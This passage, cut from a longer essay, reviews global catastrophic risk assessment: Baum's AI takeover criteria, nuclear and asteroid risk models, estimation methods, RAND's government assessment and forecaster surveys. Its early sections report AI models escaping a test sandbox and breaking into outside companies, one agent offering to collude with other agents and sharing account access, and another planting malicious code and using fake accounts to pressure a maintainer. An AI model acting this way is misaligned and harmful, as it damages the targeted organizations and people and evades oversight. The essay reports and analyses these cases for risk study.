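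The evidence on goals was mixed. An LLM is trained to pick the best next piece of text, and in principle it could do that better by seizing the world's computers. But a system that only matched patterns in text might have no concept of the outside world, and so no reason to seize anything. Baum noted that a system with so little understanding probably couldn't take over anyway. The summary now on Baum's website, that the paper found models fell short on all seven characteristics, is more reassuring than the paper itself.

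Baum recommended watching for growth in these capabilities. Significant growth could justify stronger measures, such as halting development until the danger was resolved.

### Have the warning signs appeared?

AI capabilities have advanced since Baum's assessment, most clearly in hacking. Baum wrote that LLMs would need additional capabilities to go from being a hacker's tool to carrying out attacks themselves, and they now have those capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had gained unauthorized entry to three other organizations. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) rates new models as equal to the best human hackers.

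The same incident is evidence of strategizing because the models themselves directed the attack, in which they escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company. Security expert Schneier (2026) describes a different test in which one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

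Social manipulation by AI now also occurs outside games. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. MINT Lab's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) quotes the institute's report, which describes goal-directed deception that had until recently been "largely theoretical".

Intelligence amplification and technology research are harder to judge from such incidents. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) describes models that write complex code and find software vulnerabilities with minimal prompting. Both skills are useful for building better AI and go beyond the assistant's role that Baum described. Baum's test for serious concern about amplification was whether existing models did most of the leading work on new ones. That work happens inside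 companies, and IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that no federal rule requires US companies to report on their internal models. As a result, outsiders can't easily monitor one of the most important warning signs.

The incidents are weaker evidence of dangerous goals. Schneier read the instructions for the test in which agents shared accounts and concluded that the models had found loopholes in their rules. That fits the worry that a harmless-looking goal can lead to harmful behaviour, but none of the incidents shows a model trying to take over the world.

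It also does not show that people have lost the ability to stop these systems, which is part of Baum's definition of a takeover. The UK institute ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alarm. So PT has clearly risen since 2024, but the incidents do not show how far it still is from the level needed for a takeover.

Baum's paper set no threshold at which stronger measures should begin, and the US response in mid-2026 was erratic. AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity* describes how export controls led Anthropic to disable one of its models worldwide, and how the government reversed the controls eighteen days later. Members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". A warning sign is of little use without a reliable way to measure the risk and an agreed process for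 acting on it, and Bailey argues that the United States had neither.

### Baum's view in 2026

In July 2026 Baum still considered an imminent takeover unlikely, but with "some worrying uncertainty". Baum had been sceptical in 2025 partly because of a theory that LLMs are "bags of heuristics", which rely on many rules of thumb rather than a general understanding. Baum says an April 2026 commentary records mixed progress on AI over the previous year and sets out a strategy for difficult political conditions in the United States. A July commentary covers the cybersecurity incidents and the policy response.

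Others are more alarmed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose work on gradual takeover Baum had drawn on, said in September 2026 that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The two views may be closer than they sound, because a probability of 5% would be both "unlikely" and a "meaningful risk". In the funder's example, that probability would make AI the largest risk on the list.

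### AI as a cause of other catastrophes

AI can also contribute to a catastrophe without taking over. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) warns that AI worsens existing risks, including large-scale cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between major states more likely.

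In the funder's example, if AI made nuclear war and pandemics each a fifth more likely, it would add one percentage point to the total risk. An analyst has to count that point only once, either under AI or under the other two risks. Either way, an action that keeps AI from helping people make pathogens should get credit for reducing pandemic risk. Containing a single laboratory's ASI would not reduce that risk.

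Whether AI raises or lowers cyber risk may depend on how quickly defenders adopt it. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers at first but says that investment and cooperation could shift the advantage to defenders. The Bank for International Settlements' *A Mythos moment* (2026) also finds that AI strengthens both sides, at costs that may favour attackers.

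### Harms that build up

A fault tree that ends in a takeover leaves out harms that accumulate. Society might survive cyberattacks, disinformation and job losses, but each could leave it less able to cope with the next shock. If these harms made a collapse 5% more likely each year than the year before, the annual risk would double in about fourteen years without any event that would appear in the tree.

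Baum's 2024 paper partly addresses this. Besides a sudden takeover by one system, it describes a gradual one, in which people hand over more and more of the economy and infrastructure to AI until they can no longer take back control. But a list of AI capabilities only partly captures how much people have handed over, because that is a fact about society. The gradual scenario also ends with AI in control, so it leaves out the possibility that accumulated harm brings down a society that no AI controls.

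This is a problem by Baum and Barrett's own standard. They judge an event by its effect on civilization's long-term trajectory, and a slow, permanent decline can do as much damage as a sudden one. A tree that fitted their definition would have permanent harm to civilization at the top, with takeover as only one of the branches below. Analysts would then need a model that follows society over time to work out how smaller harms add up.

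## Has the assessment been carried out, and can its numbers be trusted?

GCRI has analysed parts of the problem in detail, but it appears never to have published a ranking of all the risks and actions. Baum's summer 2026 survey of past and current work lists no such ranking. It includes risk models for nuclear war and AI, and studies of particular actions and technologies, such as refuges for survivors, ways to feed people after a catastrophe, and nanotechnology. This work belongs to the first two steps of the 2015 plan. None of it carries out the third step, comparing the actions with what people are already doing.

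GCRI seems to have begun detailed studies without first building the broad, shallow model that Barrett had suggested. It is therefore hard to know whether those studies dealt with the uncertainties that most affect the ranking.

### The nuclear war models

Nuclear war is the most developed part of the assessment. In 2013, Baum and colleagues modelled one scenario for war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for a real attack. Two GCRI reports from 2018 are much broader. The first, on the probability of nuclear war, covers 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and a false alarm set off by a bear. The second, on the harm from nuclear war, covers five effects of nuclear detonations: heat, blast, ionizing radiation, the electromagnetic pulse, and how people perceive the attack.

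The incidents matter because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, and it is hard to estimate the probability of a rare event from a count of zero. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of an asteroid strike with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would have about a 67% chance of containing no strike, but it might contain several near misses, which would allow a better estimate.

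An analyst still has to judge how close each incident came to war. Suppose the 60 incidents are spread over 1945 to 2018 and that incidents continue at the same rate. The probability of nuclear war over a century is then about 8% if each incident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to one, and about 56% if each has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Both per-incident chances are invented, but real estimates differ at least as much. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organization RAND, found estimates for this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%.

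### Asteroids as a test case

Such ranges lead to the main objection to GCRI's project, that the probabilities are too uncertain to use for ranking actions. The objection should be weakest for asteroids, because the physics is simple, craters record past impacts, and astronomers can track the asteroids.

Baum and Barrett describe a 2016 study by Reinhardt and colleagues as perhaps the most detailed analysis of asteroid risk at that time. Most researchers had considered only an asteroid's diameter, but Reinhardt and colleagues also included its speed, angle and density, and the density of the ground it hits. Earlier researchers had found that only asteroids at least a kilometre wide could cause a cataclysm. Reinhardt and colleagues put the minimum at about 300 metres, and found that most of the risk came from asteroids between 300 metres and a kilometre wide.

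But Reinhardt and colleagues defined a cataclysm by the energy released, not by the harm to people, which is what matters to the assessment. Nobody knows how well society would cope after such an impact. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of catastrophes the largest uncertainty in the field, and say that researchers have studied it much less than the causes.

The estimated probability of a global catastrophe can depend heavily on whether the loss of one country could bring down the rest through famine or war. According to Willis and colleagues, an asteroid about 300 metres wide, large enough to devastate a country, hits Earth about once in 100,000 years. One about three kilometres wide, which could devastate the world, hits about once in 10 million years. If losing one country could bring down the rest, the risk of a global catastrophe from asteroids is close to the first figure. If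 civilization is sturdier, the risk may be closer to the second. Better telescopes would not narrow this hundredfold gap, because it comes from uncertainty about how well civilization would withstand the loss.

An analyst who is too optimistic about how people cope with famine will underestimate the risks from asteroids, nuclear war and volcanic eruptions. Because the three estimates share this error, comparisons among them are somewhat more reliable than the separate estimates. Comparisons between any of them and an AI takeover don't benefit much.

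### The exchange over methods

In a review first published in 2020, Beard and colleagues rated the methods researchers use to estimate the probability of global catastrophes. They asked whether each method makes good use of the evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, whether small research groups can apply it, and whether its results are useful for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
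|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |

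GCRI's main AI model is a fault tree. A Bayesian network is a more flexible diagram in which each factor has a table showing how its probability depends on the factors that influence it. It can directly represent the earlier example of the careful and careless developers, where carelessness made both containment and safe goals more likely to fail. But the analyst has to supply many more conditional probabilities, and when evidence is scarce, the initial guesses strongly affect the result.

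Researchers who agree on the structure of a simple model can still get very different answers from it. Two groups used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, according to Beard and colleagues. An action to prevent laboratory accidents could be near the top of GCRI's ranking on one estimate and near the bottom on the other.

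For AI, every estimate in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Beard and colleagues accept expert opinion but want researchers to collect it more carefully. They recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They point out that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few of the experts who offered estimates reported any such training.

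Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that the probability of a permanent catastrophe depends on the severity of the events that might cause it. For example, if one nuclear war in ten would lead to permanent collapse, a 3% chance of nuclear war means a 0.3% chance of permanent collapse from nuclear war. Baum also found that the best methods are the hardest to use, so better estimates will require large investments, and argued that researchers should design their analyses to support decisions.

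Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility but thought the field could easily improve on both. They seem right that improvement is easy, since training people to judge their own uncertainty and writing down assumptions both take little effort. But neither would close a gap of seven orders of magnitude if the underlying evidence is missing.

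### How accurate do the estimates need to be?

Baum and Barrett reply to the objection that some decisions don't require accurate estimates. If one action reduces two risks, it matters less which of the two is larger. They add that the size of the risks still matters when comparing different actions.

In the earlier example, a funder who can afford only one action must compare resilience, which cuts total risk by 0.9 percentage points, with safer AI design, which removes 24% of the AI risk. Safer AI design cuts total risk by 1.2 points if the AI risk is 5%, but by only 0.24 points if it is 1%. It is the better choice only if the AI risk is above 3.75%, and the synergy does not help determine whether it is.

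The reply fails for actions that reduce one risk and increase another. If an action removes a fraction a of risk A and adds a fraction b to risk B, it lowers the total only if

A / B > b / a

Suppose an action reduces risk A by a tenth and increases risk B by a twentieth. It is worthwhile only if A is more than half as large as B. If researchers know only that A is between a tenth of B and ten times B, they can't tell whether the action does good or harm. That knowledge would be enough to approve an action that reduces A by a fifth and increases B by a hundredth, since A then only has to be more than a twentieth as large as B.

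So even poor estimates can settle a lopsided tradeoff. This assumes that researchers know a and b, which is often optimistic, as the dispute over nuclear explosives and asteroids showed.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

The United States has come closest to an official assessment of many risks together. A 2022 law, now part of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk in almost the same words as GCRI. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on the subject every ten years, with expert estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years.

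Willis and colleagues wrote the first assessment for the department. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They reviewed published research and asked the same questions about each risk: how a catastrophe might happen, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk is changing, and what could reduce it. The harms they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings.

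RAND's researchers did not make probabilities their main result. There is too little evidence for some of the risks, and the six arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They also doubted that structured elicitation of expert opinion would help much with very new or poorly understood risks. Beard and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. RAND's approach makes it easier to see where the evidence is weak, but a funder choosing between AI and nuclear war still has to compare the two, even without probabilities.

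Willis and colleagues found little evidence or rigorous modelling on AI risk. They treated AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for example if a faulty warning system led a leader to believe a nuclear attack was under way. They thought the risk would probably grow over the next decade but could not say by how much, and found inadequate evidence that AI would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they considered. AI systems have since broken into other companies' computers, and the law doesn't require another assessment until 2033.

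The assessment lists actions against each risk, from a pause in AI development to food stockpiles, without ranking them. Willis and colleagues favour combining actions, especially ones that address several risks. They also prefer strategies that work reasonably well in many scenarios to a strategy that is optimal in one.

RAND's approach can lead to a different choice from GCRI's method. Suppose the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI risk is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 1%. Safer AI design then cuts risk by about 1.0 point on average, while resilience cuts it by 0.9 points in either case. Safer AI design has the higher expected value, but RAND's approach would tend to favour resilience. Someone who maximizes expected value would object that choosing resilience gives up a tenth of a point for nothing. The best reply is that the 80% is itself a guess, and if the true figure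 is below about 69%, resilience has the higher expected value too.

### The forecasters' estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides the kind of numbers that RAND avoided. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). It asked how likely a catastrophe was to kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years, first counting only catastrophes caused by AI and then counting those from any cause.

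Respondents considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share among experts was 67% assuming rapid progress and about 30% assuming slow progress.

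These figures leave about 5 percentage points of risk from other causes in both scenarios, since 2% is 30% of a total of roughly 7%. This calculation is rough because medians don't subtract exactly, but it suggests that the experts do not expect rapid AI progress to make other catastrophes much less likely. Reducing those other risks is the main benefit that might justify launching a superintelligence.

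The two-thirds share depends on the rapid scenario. It also counts deaths, so it includes catastrophes from which civilization would recover and leaves out a slow, permanent decline. If AI catastrophes are more likely than others to end in extinction, AI accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected long-term harm. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a low share saw the other routes as substantial risks of their own.

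Beard and colleagues explain that combining many judgments improves accuracy if people judge independently, but doesn't remove biases that the whole group shares. AI experts may overrate the importance of their own field, and they have no special knowledge of volcanoes or nuclear strategy. Forecasts of a much smaller event count somewhat against the suspicion that they overrate AI. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. The public's median was 35%.

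Even a perfect estimate of AI's share of the risk would not show which action is best. Suppose AI accounts for 10 points of risk and everything else for 5. Removing a twentieth of the AI risk cuts the total by half a point, while removing a fifth of the other risk cuts it by one point. If both cost the same, reducing the other risk is better.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 24 US-based experts, run to identify the most promising measures against AI catastrophes. The study covers only AI, so it can't show whether those measures are better than arms control.

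### Do the results change decisions?

An accurate ranking would not reduce any risk unless somebody acted on it. Baum and Barrett describe three ways to bring that about. One is the direct approach, in which researchers present their findings to decision makers. Mikhail Gorbachev reported that research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, influenced his efforts to reduce nuclear risk. The fame of Carl Sagan, the astronomer who publicized the research, helped. The direct approach often fails because people have different ethics or have political, cultural or economic reasons to reject what experts tell them, as with climate change and vaccines.

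The second approach, called mainstreaming, attaches a neglected issue to one that people already care about. Specialists in natural hazards developed it for communities that were vulnerable to disasters but more concerned about economic development. Baum and Barrett suggest raising the risk of superintelligence in discussions of unemployment, since a machine that could do nearly any job would be relevant to both. The danger is that a government could respond only to the more popular issue, for example by funding retraining for workers while doing nothing about AI escaping human control.

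The third approach relies on co-benefits and need not mention catastrophe. People may walk more for their health, or use less energy to save money, and reduce environmental risks in the process. This lowers an action's cost in the cost-effectiveness formula, because nobody has to be paid or persuaded to do what they already want. The approach works best for environmental risks, since it is harder to see what private benefit would lead an AI company to delay a profitable product.

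All three depend on talking to the people who would have to act. Baum and Barrett want researchers to use what they learn to revise the analysis, dropping actions that nobody is able to take and raising the estimated cost of those that people resist. This makes the ranking more practical, but also makes it depend on current politics. Researchers might drop an arms treaty because today's officials refuse to consider it, even if voters could replace those officials or change their minds.

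### Baum's turn to democratic participation

By July 2026, Baum had come to see a related fault in how risk experts work, including in Baum's own career. They typically give politically neutral advice directly to officials. That can improve policy, but it leaves out ordinary citizens and doesn't build the political strength needed when officials go wrong. Baum now thinks experts should help citizens organize to fight for better policies. A series of articles that began in April 2025 covers the decline of public participation in the United States, the influence of money on policy, and the record of campaigns with and without broad public involvement.

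*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) had already called for deliberative democratic processes in the study of human futures and catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp focus on how researchers study the risks, whereas Baum focuses mainly on who has the power to reduce them.

As evidence that citizen campaigns work, Baum cites the 1980s nuclear arms control movement, which helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a nuclear war. Climate campaigners in the 2010s failed while they relied on insiders and succeeded after they involved the grassroots. These cases are suggestive, but it is hard to isolate the effect of public pressure. In the 1980s, research also reached Gorbachev directly, and Sagan's fame brought the same findings to the public.

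Public pressure can also increase risk. Baum cites opposition to nuclear power as harmful advocacy based on misperceptions of the risks of different energy sources. GCRI's own work treats nuclear power as a tradeoff between climate risk and nuclear weapons risk. Citizens deciding whether to campaign for or against a power station would therefore need an estimate of which effect is larger, which the assessment has not yet supplied.
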